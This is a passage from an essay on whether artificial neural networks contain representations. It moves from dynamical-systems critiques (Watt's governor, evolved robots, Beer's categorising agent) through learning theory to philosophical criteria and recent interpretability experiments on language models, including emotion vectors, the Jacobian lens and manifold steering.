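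His other complaint is about time. In most artificial networks, every signal takes exactly one tick of a clock to reach the next unit. In a physical network, signals take different times to travel, and the delays can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a unit simply reverses the value it had *d* milliseconds ago:

x(t) = −x(t − d)

Its activity repeats every 2d milliseconds, where d is the delay. With the same weight, a delay of 10 milliseconds can produce 50 cycles a second and a delay of 20 milliseconds can produce 25, so studying only the weights would not reveal the difference.

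The dynamical camp's best-known example, from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two arms with heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the rising arms close the steam valve; if it slows down, the arms fall and open the valve. Another device could get the same result by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but Watt's governor has no such steps. Arm angle and engine speed continuously influence each other, and van Gelder argued that "representation" is too crude a word for this relation. Critics reply that the angle represents the speed to the valve. At a steady speed, an arm of length *l* settles where cos θ = g/(lω²), with ω the spindle's speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity, so a 30-centimetre arm hangs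 at about 48° at 7 radians per second and at 59° at 8. Van Gelder answers that this correspondence fails whenever the speed is changing, because the arms need time to swing. That seems a weak answer, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature it indicates.

### Networks that never settle

*For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (1994), by Harvey's Sussex colleague Michael Wheeler, starts from the trouble that early robots had with the real world. Shakey built a symbolic model of its surroundings, planned in the model, then acted. Its designers had to put it in nearly static rooms containing a few blocks, with faces painted different colours so that it could find the edges. In a changing world, such a robot has to keep its model up to date and work out which changes matter, which can take longer than an animal under threat has to react. Herbert, a later robot with no central model, wandered the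 crowded halls of MIT and collected empty drink cans.

Wheeler thought that standard neural networks mostly don't escape the old picture. When such a network receives an input, its activity moves to an attractor, a state that nearby states move towards. We can easily treat the input as a question and the attractor as the answer, but this depends on the input staying constant. A network inside a moving body gets a different input at every moment, partly because of the body's own movements, and its activity may consist entirely of transients, the paths that lead towards attractors.

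A single slow unit is enough to see how this can happen. Let its activation *y* move towards its input *I* at this rate:

τ dy/dt = −y + I

If the time constant τ is 5 seconds and the input jumps to a new value every second, the unit covers only 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, of the distance to its target before the target moves again. Wheeler cites networks that Yamauchi and Beer evolved to produce a fixed sequence of outputs in response to outside triggers. As long as the triggers kept coming, the networks did the task correctly while spending most of their time on transients.

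He argues that an attractor the network never reaches can't be a representation, because it can't cause anything. He also argues that a transient that correlates with the environment isn't a representation unless some identifiable part of the network detects and uses it. If the parts all influence one another continuously, he thinks it is no longer useful to describe them as sending and receiving messages.

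The first point is right but proves little. The slow unit never settles, but its activation is always an average of its recent inputs, with the latest counting most, and another part of the network could use that average. The second point is stronger, but it leads back to Harvey's question about S, which we have to answer separately for each network.

### A robot that finds the middle of an arena

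Wheeler also describes a case where the dynamical approach made predictions that came true. Phil Husbands, Harvey and Dave Cliff simulated a robot in a circular arena with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling. The robot had to get to the centre quickly from any starting point and stay there. They evolved its network and the arrangement of its visual sensors together, starting with random designs and letting the more successful ones contribute more to each new generation. They did not specify what any unit should mean or how many internal units the network should have.

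They analysed one of the evolved networks, C2, by first removing the units and connections that did nothing. This left the pathways from the sensors to the motors, and they worked out when each one became active. Then they mapped what the robot would see from each position in the arena. They combined these results into a phase portrait, a diagram that shows where the robot will go from every possible state. The portrait had a single attractor, a tiny circle around the centre, and every starting state led there. The robot should therefore always succeed, and it did so in tests.

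C2 had evolved in an arena with a wall of height 15. When the researchers lowered the wall to 5, the robot saw different things from the same positions, so they had to draw a new phase portrait. It had two attractors, both corresponding to success, which tests also confirmed.

This is a real explanation, because it predicted behaviour in surroundings the network had not evolved for, and it didn't use a unit for "wall" or "centre". But it needed an exact account of how the robot's sensor signals depended on its position. Although the researchers gave up assigning contents to the inside of the network, they still needed the relation between its inputs and the world, which Peschl and Riegler had hoped to leave out. Wheeler notes that the arena's symmetry made such a simple map possible.

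### Circles, diamonds and an agent with fourteen neurons

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) studies a task that looks more like thinking than finding the centre of a room does. A simulated agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The obvious explanation of this ability is that the agent has one internal state for "circle" and another for "diamond".

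The objects fall from above, and the agent can only move left and right underneath them. It has seven distance sensors that point upwards in a fan. Each feeds a sensory neuron, and these feed five interneurons, all connected to one another, which drive two motor neurons. The state *yⱼ* of each neuron changes continuously:

τⱼ dyⱼ/dt = −yⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ σ(yᵢ + bᵢ) + Iⱼ

The first term on the right makes the state decay. The sum adds the signals from other neurons, each shifted by a bias *bᵢ* and passed through the squashing curve σ, and *Iⱼ* is the input from a sensor, if the neuron has one. The time constant τⱼ determines how quickly the neuron reacts. A genetic algorithm set the weights, biases and time constants by varying and selecting whole agents. A good agent was close to the circles and far from the diamonds when the shapes landed.

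The best agent moves underneath an object, scans it by going back and forth, and then either stays or leaves, rather than classifying it at a glance. Its movements therefore determine what it senses, which in turn determines how it moves next.

Beer analysed the agent at three levels: the whole coupled system of network, body and object; the separate contributions of agent and environment to it; and the properties of the neurons behind the agent's share. A much simplified version shows what such an explanation looks like. Let *x* be the horizontal distance between the agent and the object, and suppose the coupled system behaves like this:

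Circle: dx/dt = −x

Diamond: dx/dt = x − x³

With a circle, every distance shrinks towards 0, which is an attractor. With a diamond, 0 repels and there are attractors at 1 and −1. If the agent starts at a distance of 0.1, then after three units of time it is at about 0.005 with a circle and 0.90 with a diamond. It has caught the circle and avoided the diamond, although neither equation has a variable that stands for the shape. Beer's agent is far more complicated, and the hard part of his analysis is finding out how the network produces the motion, rather than simply writing down equations for it.

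Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the work, calls it a tour de force and reads it as an attempt to extend dynamical explanations to behaviours that seem suited to the traditional approach. I doubt that anyone who prefers representational explanations has to object to the analysis. Once the agent starts to move away from a diamond, its internal state differs from the state it would have under a circle, so a probe could tell the two apart. The dynamicist can accept this and say that the label "diamond" adds nothing to an account that already predicts every movement.

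Beer later studied what the label might add. In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), he and Paul Williams analysed an agent that sees two objects one after the other and has to respond to the second according to how its size compares with the first. They analysed it once with dynamical systems theory and once with information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an object is equally likely to be large or small, a neuron whose state always differs between the two carries one bit about its size. If the state identifies each size correctly only 90% of the time, the neuron carries about 0.53 bits.

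The information analysis traced how information about the objects' sizes moved through the agent and combined into a decision. The dynamical analysis described the geometry and timing that made this combination work. Beer and Williams treated the two analyses as views of one process and proposed a way to relate them, which makes the choice between them much less contentious. Carrying information is still a weaker condition than representing, since smoke carries information about a fire without representing it. But an agent that compares a present object with a past one needs its internal state to do more than carry information in the way smoke does.

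### Tasks about things that are not there

Clark and Josefa Toribio had raised this difficulty in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They argued that the dynamical camp chose examples that favoured its case. The governor is always connected to the engine, and Beer's circle is always overhead. Other tasks are "representation-hungry". Some concern things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as planning a trip to a city one has never visited. Others require the same response to things with no obvious physical similarity, such as a diamond ring and a stamp that are both valuable.

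One reply is that a system can sometimes use its surroundings in place of memory. *Reactive Agents and Perceptual Ambiguity* compared agents with and without internal memory on a task of the kind Beer studied, where identical sensations sometimes call for different actions. Both kinds managed the task, and the agents with memory used it. An agent without memory might, for example, move left after one event and right after another, so that its position later affects what it senses. But this strategy requires an environment where the agent can leave such traces, and it isn't much help when the agent is only considering a trip it might take.

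Another reply is that memory is itself a dynamical process. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes a task in which a network must remember the frequency of a stimulus through a delay. It can do this with a line attractor, a continuous line of states where its activity can settle. The network settles at a different point on the line for each frequency.

A single unit that feeds its own activation back to itself works in a similar way. With a feedback weight *w* and no input, it obeys:

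τ dy/dt = −y + wy

If *w* is exactly 1, the two terms cancel and *y* stays at the value the stimulus gave it. If *w* is 0.95 and τ is a tenth of a second, *y* decays with a time constant of 0.1/0.05, or 2 seconds. After a delay of 3 seconds, about 22% of it is left.

The dynamics explain how the network holds a representation of the frequency in memory, so they aren't an alternative to representation. The position on the line corresponds to one frequency, persists after the stimulus has gone, and is available for a later decision. If it drifts, the decision will be based on the wrong frequency. The position therefore does what people expect of a map about as well as anything inside a network could.

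Some critics of representation accept that some kinds of thinking may need it. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, holds that most intelligent behaviour does without representations, and gives the example of an arctic fox, which doesn't worry about what ice is. But he thinks people do need representations to contemplate black holes or imagine Narnia, and that we have no theory of these representations yet. He also thinks we shouldn't look for their origins in the "cognitive maps" and "internal models" that neuroscientists attribute to animals. Wheeler concedes that the traditional framework may be right for reasoning that isn't coupled to the environment, though he doubts that much human thought is like that.

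The concession is a large one for language models, because much of what they do is representation-hungry by Clark and Toribio's description. A model that answers a question about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow has only words as input. One that detects sarcasm has to treat many sentences alike even though they share no vocabulary.

The successes of the dynamical programme also involve very small systems. Beer's agent has 14 neurons, and the arena's symmetry reduced the robot's situation to two dimensions. GPT-2 XL's residual stream alone has 1,600 dimensions. In a transformer, the loop a dynamicist would want to study runs mostly through the text the model writes. Dynamical tools could still be useful there, particularly for models that act on their surroundings, but anything as simple as C2's phase portrait is unlikely to describe the whole system.

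Harvey wrote that his networks would be harder to analyse but still possible to build, and that when networks are evolved, it may be enough to judge their behaviour without knowing how they work. Companies have taken much the same approach to large language models, with training in place of evolution, and interpretability researchers now have to explain the resulting models.

### The recipe instead of the product

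Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge of those objects is in millions of weights. Some neuroscientists conjecture from this that the rules by which brains develop and learn may also be much easier to understand than the resulting brains. If so, it would be more sensible to study those rules.

The recipe for training a network consists of an architecture, data, an objective and a learning rule. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) relates each of these to the brain. The architecture corresponds to the structure a brain has before it learns, and the data to its experience. The objective is meant to explain why neurons in a given region respond to particular things, and the learning rule is meant to explain how the brain adjusts itself. Such explanations resemble those in evolutionary biology, which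 explain an organ by the conditions that shaped it.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks alike fit huge numbers of adjustable connections to huge numbers of examples, without discovering the rules that generated the examples. They call this direct fit. Such a system does well on new cases that lie among those it has seen, a region they call the interpolation zone, and badly outside it.

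To demonstrate this, they trained a network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with *x* between −5 and 5. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units each and about 180,600 weights, although one number could describe the wave. It was as accurate as the true formula on new points in the same range, but it failed on points outside it, up to 15 in either direction. Likewise, a recurrent network trained on waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second could continue new waves within that range but not slower or faster ones.

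Even a crude method shows this pattern of success and failure. Suppose the curve is y = sin x, the known points are free of noise and spaced 0.001 apart, and we answer every question by copying the y value of the nearest known point. Between known points, the error is at most about 0.0005. But at x = 15 the nearest known point is x = 5, so we would answer sin 5, which is −0.96, when the right answer is 0.65.

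Direct fit can work even when no simple rule exists. When Hasson and colleagues replaced the wave outside its original range with an arbitrary curve from a random walk, and trained the same network on the whole range, it learned that too. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a network on photographs with shuffled labels. It memorised nearly all the labels but learned nothing it could use on new photographs. With the correct labels, the same network, objective and learning rule produced a classifier that generalised, so only the data could explain the difference.

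Hasson and colleagues say that we may find something like a sine function inside their network, but only because they put one into the training data. They think it may be as misleading to say that a brain represents whatever an experimenter varied as to say that the network represents a sine function. I think this conclusion is hasty. A state doesn't stop representing something because we know how training produced it, any more than a photograph stops showing a dog because we know how cameras work. They also say that, with dense enough data, the internal space of a network generally reflects the task-relevant structure of the outside world, a claim Peschl and Riegler would hardly have accepted.

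### What a theory of training can predict

Direct fit lets researchers predict how a network will perform on particular kinds of cases. FaceNet learned to recognise faces from 200 million images of 8 million people. Hasson and colleagues predict that it would recognise East Asian people poorly if it were trained without East Asian faces. People often have the same difficulty with faces of a group they rarely meet. A developer can act on this prediction by adding the missing photographs to the training data, without examining the network's internals.

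Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want quantitative predictions. They argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would describe networks roughly as statistical mechanics describes gases. Like statistical mechanics, it mostly predicts totals and averages.

One of its results concerns the order in which networks learn. Take the smallest possible deep network, with two weights in a row and no squashing curve, so that its output is w₂w₁x. The right answer is *s* times *x*, and *s* measures how strong this regularity is in the data. If the weights start out equal and we train in very small steps with x = 1, their product *a* grows at this rate:

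da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because *a* is tiny, then fast, then slow again as *a* approaches *s*. If *a* starts at 0.001, a regularity of strength 3 is half learned after about 1.3 units of time, and one of strength 1 after about 3.5. Under suitable assumptions about the data and starting weights, larger networks without nonlinear activation functions can learn many regularities this way, each at its own rate, with the strong ones first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before complicated ones, although the exact formula no longer holds.

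Another result predicts how curved the loss becomes. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½cw², where *w* is the displacement from the minimum and *c* is the curvature. One training step with step size η turns *w* into (1 − ηc)w. If η is 0.1 and *c* is 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so it shrinks. If *c* is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it grows without limit. The boundary is at c = 2/η, here 20. Researchers trained three architectures on a standard set of small photographs, using every example at every step. The largest curvature rose until it reached about 2/η, then stayed close to it. So one can predict this property of the trained network from the step size alone.

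Some of this applies to very large models. Their loss falls as a power of their size, the amount of data or the computing power, as in:

L = C·N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in the number of weights would cut the loss by about 21%. Theory has also shown how to choose step sizes on a small model and use them on a large one. In these respects, the study of training has scaled much better than the study of dynamics. But the power laws came from measurement, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the value of α in realistic settings. They expect that working up to language models from first principles will take considerable time. In 2020, *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* called the link from objective, architecture and training to the finished network "typically not rigorous".

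The theory also bears on whether hidden units will represent anything. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learned to imitate a "teacher" network of three. Two runs differed only in a constant that multiplies the output. With the constant at 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and gathered around the three directions the teacher used. With the constant at 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved from their random starting values because tiny changes in many units were enough to change the output.

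A researcher who looked for the teacher's three features would find them in the first network's hidden units, but in the second network would mostly find the random directions the units started with. Both networks learned from the same data with the same objective, so we can predict which kind of hidden units to expect only from the rest of the training recipe, here a single constant.

### One network, one mistake

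Suppose a face recognition system lets a stranger into an office because it mistakes her for an employee. If we know how the system was trained, we can say how often it makes such errors, and perhaps that it makes them more often for people like her. That doesn't explain why the system confused her with that employee, or show whether glasses would have prevented the error.

If we trained a second network from different random weights, but with the same architecture, data, objective and learning rule, it could easily reject the stranger and admit someone else, even if its error rate were the same. The four shared factors can't explain this difference. If we also specified the starting weights and the order of the examples, we could repeat the training and reproduce the first network, but we still wouldn't have explained its mistake.

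The idea of an interpolation zone doesn't complete the explanation either. When the data are points on a line, it is easy to see whether a new point lies among the old ones. But a photograph in FaceNet's format is a list of 145,200 numbers, and almost any new photograph will differ from all the old ones in some of them. Most of these differences don't matter. FaceNet reduces each photograph to 128 numbers, placing pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. To find out whether the stranger's photograph was unusual in a way that matters, we would have to look at where the network placed it, which means examining an internal state and asking how it relates to her face.

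Simon and colleagues compare their project, a mechanics of learning, to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, but they hope it can test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that features are directions in activation space, and establish when training makes those assumptions true.

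## The case that networks do contain representations

William Ramsey, one of the three philosophers who built Network A, thinks researchers call things representations too easily. A hidden unit that responds to dogs and affects the output is a link in a causal chain. The wire in a doorbell is also such a link, because pressing the button sends a current through it that rings the bell. As with the row of dominoes, calling such a link a representation adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey challenges researchers to say what an internal state must do to count as a representation, beyond responding to one thing and causing another.

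Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that some states of language models pass a stricter test for representation than machine learning usually applies. He quotes Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal step between a network's input and output now counts as a representation, which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook", and agrees that machine learning uses the word this loosely. Defenders of representation usually base a stricter test on how a system uses its states, on how relations among the states match relations among things in the world, or on both.

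### Representation by use

Yetman proposes that an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

He claims that these are jointly enough for representation and leaves open whether all four are necessary.

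The first condition is very easy to meet because any amount of information above zero counts. If a property is present in half of all inputs, a state that indicates it correctly 51% of the time carries about 0.0003 bits about it. The other conditions are more demanding. Yetman illustrates them with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but a walker does nothing that relates to the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

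Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. How much this excludes depends on how strictly we read it. A doorbell works in all weathers, so on a lenient reading its current meets all four conditions, which would hardly satisfy Ramsey. On a stricter reading, the system would also have to respond when a visitor knocks instead of pressing the button.

Many use-based accounts also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success, because a walker who always holds the map upside down will reliably fail but still has a map. Jacqueline Harding's criteria are similar to Yetman's, except that she requires that a state be able to misrepresent. We could test this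 by altering a model's activations for a sentence with a plural subject so that they indicate a singular one. If the model then writes a singular verb, it has used the false state as we would expect.

Williams and colleagues describe how such criteria changed research on whether language models have beliefs. Two groups had trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one of them presented this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it in a way that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the states to check that the model's outputs depended on them. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief, which a state can satisfy to varying degrees.

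Yetman argues that representations drive at least part of what language models do. His main opponents think the models work by memorisation, like a look-up table with some randomness. The table can't be literal, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so a model has to handle nearly every long prompt by using something that prompt shares with others. The opponents can reply that what the prompts share is only superficial. Yetman argues that this kind of explanation fails in some important cases, and that representation explains them better. He takes no position on whether the models represent the world or merely features of text.

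### Representation by structure

The marks on a map together represent a city because the distances between them correspond to the distances between places. On the structural view, a network's states likewise represent a set of things because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things.

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied this idea to neural networks. He proposed that the content of an activation pattern depends on its position among the network's other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that we can't compare positions in two networks unless their spaces have the same dimensions, and no two brains have the same neurons. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) answered them in *Content and Cluster Analysis* by comparing the distances between patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Suppose that one network has two hidden units, another has three,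 and they respond to three animals like this:

| Animal | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Wolf | (3, 0) | (6, 14, 3) |
| Trout | (0, 4) | (4, 0, 8) |

In the first network, the distances are 3 from dog to wolf, 4 from dog to trout and 5 from wolf to trout. In the second, they are 9, 12 and 15. The second network has the same arrangement at three times the size, even though the patterns look unrelated and we couldn't pair up the units.

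Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with backpropagation to sort colours into categories, varying how the input coded the colours and how many hidden units each network had. The hidden layers still had similar patterns of distance between their activations for different colours, so two networks can be alike in a way that comparing single units would not reveal.

Comparing distances also avoids some of the arbitrariness in the choice of units, because rotating a space leaves its distances unchanged. Stretching the space does change them. If we double the first unit's activation in the first network and halve its outgoing weights, the outputs stay the same, but the wolf is now 6 from the dog, and the dog is closer to the trout than to the wolf.

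Critics object that this kind of similarity is easy to produce. Networks that receive the same inputs may preserve the distances between those inputs, and even random weights often do so roughly. Laakso and Cottrell partly addressed this objection by using different input codes, but an untrained network would be a useful baseline here too.

A deeper difficulty is that distances alone don't determine what each state stands for. Imagine seven states evenly spaced around a ring, one for each day of the week. If we move every label one place round, so that the state for Monday becomes the state for Tuesday, all the distances between days stay the same. The ring also matches the seven notes of a musical scale. To rule out these readings, a defender of a structural account has to show how the system uses the ring. For example, the system might answer "What day is four days after Monday?" by moving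 four places from the state that "Monday" produces. In practice, structural accounts usually have to appeal to how a system uses its states as well as to the distances between them.

### A model that represents only as a whole

A network might also represent something as a whole even if its parts don't represent anything in particular. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, defends a view of this kind by comparing networks with other scientific models. In a linear regression that predicts a house's price from its size and age, nearly every term corresponds to some aspect of houses. But a lattice gas automaton, which simulates a fluid with simple rules on a grid, reproduces the large-scale flow even though nothing in the fluid corresponds to the grid. Anyone who took the automaton for a detailed picture of the fluid would draw false conclusions.

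Duede thinks we should treat deep networks more like the lattice gas. A network's inputs and outputs stand for properties of a real system, so the network represents that system, but only as a highly idealised model. He sees no good evidence that, in general, units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of the system.

One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, which is the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers who studied it reported that its first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent such things. By the use-based standard, too, the grouping is only evidence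 that the layer contains information about the elements. One could test whether the network uses that information by replacing the internal state for sodium with the one for potassium and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

He also argues that if every unit takes part in representing everything, then changing one weight affects everything, and only the whole function can be said to represent anything. This now looks too strong for at least some models. Tigges and colleagues could silence most of a language model's expert neurons on each pass while hardly raising its loss, so the computation for any one token is far from evenly spread across those neurons.

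Duede's view is less opposed to Yetman's than it seems. He considers it trivially true that activation patterns are representations in the functional sense, which neuroscientists use when they describe a pattern by its effect on behaviour. A network could use a state to track sodium in its input even if no part of the network mirrored how sodium atoms bond, so evidence for such a state would not show that the network is a detailed model of chemistry.

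### Emotion concepts that change a model's choices

Several teams published large intervention experiments in 2026. In April, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, spread over 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

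To test whether the vectors merely responded to emotional words, they varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, felt great and wanted more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the message was cheerful. The vectors also reflected negation. In early layers, the activation was much the same whether the user was feeling an emotion or "not feeling" it, but by the late layers the activation for the negated version had fallen almost to zero.

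In the main test, the researchers asked the model to choose between two activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. They used 64 activities, which made 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating used for chess players. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71), and the reverse was true of "hostile" (−0.74).

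They then added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the altered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than changing the model's preferences with a single vector, because the natural activations predicted the effects of the artificial ones.

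By Yetman's criteria, the vectors carry information that the model uses, but exactly what they represent is less certain. Any strongly positive state might make an activity more attractive, so the preference test doesn't show that the "blissful" vector represents bliss in particular. The experiment also includes no clear case in which the model made an error because it relied on the wrong emotion.

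*World Properties without World Models* (2026) weakens part of the evidence from stories. It repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors also identified the emotions, even in stories on new topics that never named them. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and whose wife has left him contains many words that often occur near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. Directions learned from the stories did better than the vectors for the emotion words, by 6 to 28 percentage points, but the word vectors already contained much of the information. Word vectors don't explain the results of steering, however, and the "not" in "not feeling sad" would barely change their average.

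Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood, a state that would track a character's emotion even when the conversation was about something else. A probe trained on dialogues identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary texts that activated the probe most had little to do with emotion. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they did not claim to have found a lasting mood. The vectors they did find encode whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, so they don't stay active as a mood would, but the same pattern returns when the emotion becomes relevant again.

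### Words a model holds without writing them

Anthropic's researchers also looked for internal states that a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations h would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

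J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. An activation along the "orange" direction generally makes the model more likely to write "orange" at some point, though not necessarily immediately.

They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

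A larger version covered fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, and compared different parts of the model's state. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation that a concept produces and split it in two. One part was the closest match they could build from 16 lens directions, and the other was whatever remained. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often a swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers:

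| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept built from lens directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The part built from lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the concept's activation. Swapping the rest had no effect when the relevant lens directions were also held at their original values. Without that control, the 5% might have suggested a second route to the answer.

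This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words. Other tests depend less on that choice. In one, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", although the output contained only the copied sentence. In another, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, and the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

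Nothing in the text the model was copying corresponds to an orange or a seven, so these states stand in for something absent, which the states of the governor and Beer's agent never had to do. The prompt still contained the instruction to think of citrus fruits, but not the word "orange". Anthropic also reports that the model can use a single lens direction for several purposes, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active. This range of uses is better explained if the direction represents France than if it only makes the model more likely to write the word. When researchers blocked all the lens directions, the model still wrote fluently but lost its more complex abilities.

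A property can be represented without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, the word did appear. The model must have used the grammatical property both times, so the lens finds only what the model is ready to name. The lens also doesn't show how the states are arranged in relation to one another, which the structural account requires.

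The title of the work refers to a theory of consciousness, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the findings with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the work was under way, and some later experiments responded to their questions. This is useful scrutiny from outside the company, but not an independent replication of the experiments.

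### Days of the week on a curve

Both Anthropic studies treat a concept as a direction, so that more of the concept means moving further along a straight line. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit this description because they form a cycle. Earlier researchers had found that language models' activations for the days lie in a ring.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues at Goodfire and several universities tested whether the shape affects what a model does in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the open model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the right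 answer is Friday, for example, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a ring.

If the two shapes correspond, points that are far apart along one curve should be far apart along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with straight-line distances through activation space. They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the resulting outputs departed from those the model normally produces:

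| Task | Correlation with output distances: curve | Correlation: straight line | Departure from normal outputs: curve | Departure: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve took the answer through the days in order. On a straight path, the answer tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and words that weren't days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

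To see why, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday, are each about 0.81 from that midpoint, almost as far as they are from each other. The midpoint therefore isn't a mixture of Wednesday and Thursday in any useful sense.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through the model's normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit was 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect. But they searched only 32 dimensions, chosen from the same activations that defined the curve, which made the curve easier to find again.

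This comes closer than the Anthropic studies to what a structural theorist wants, because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the days, and changing a state's position in the structure changes the answer accordingly. But layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the answers are also days, so the ring might represent the answer the model is about to give more than the days.

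Another of their experiments makes it less likely that such shapes are just left over from training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, so the model would not have learned the arrangement from ordinary text. They then gave it a long list of the words met on a random walk across the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet on which distances matched those among the outputs (r = 0.99). The researchers could move the activations along the sheet in one direction to change the horizontal position the model used for its predictions without changing the vertical position.

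Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley. Its activations for different positions of the car lay along a folded curve. When they moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the image blurred and then the car jumped. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the activations themselves, so the 0.99 is less impressive than it looks and the images are better evidence.

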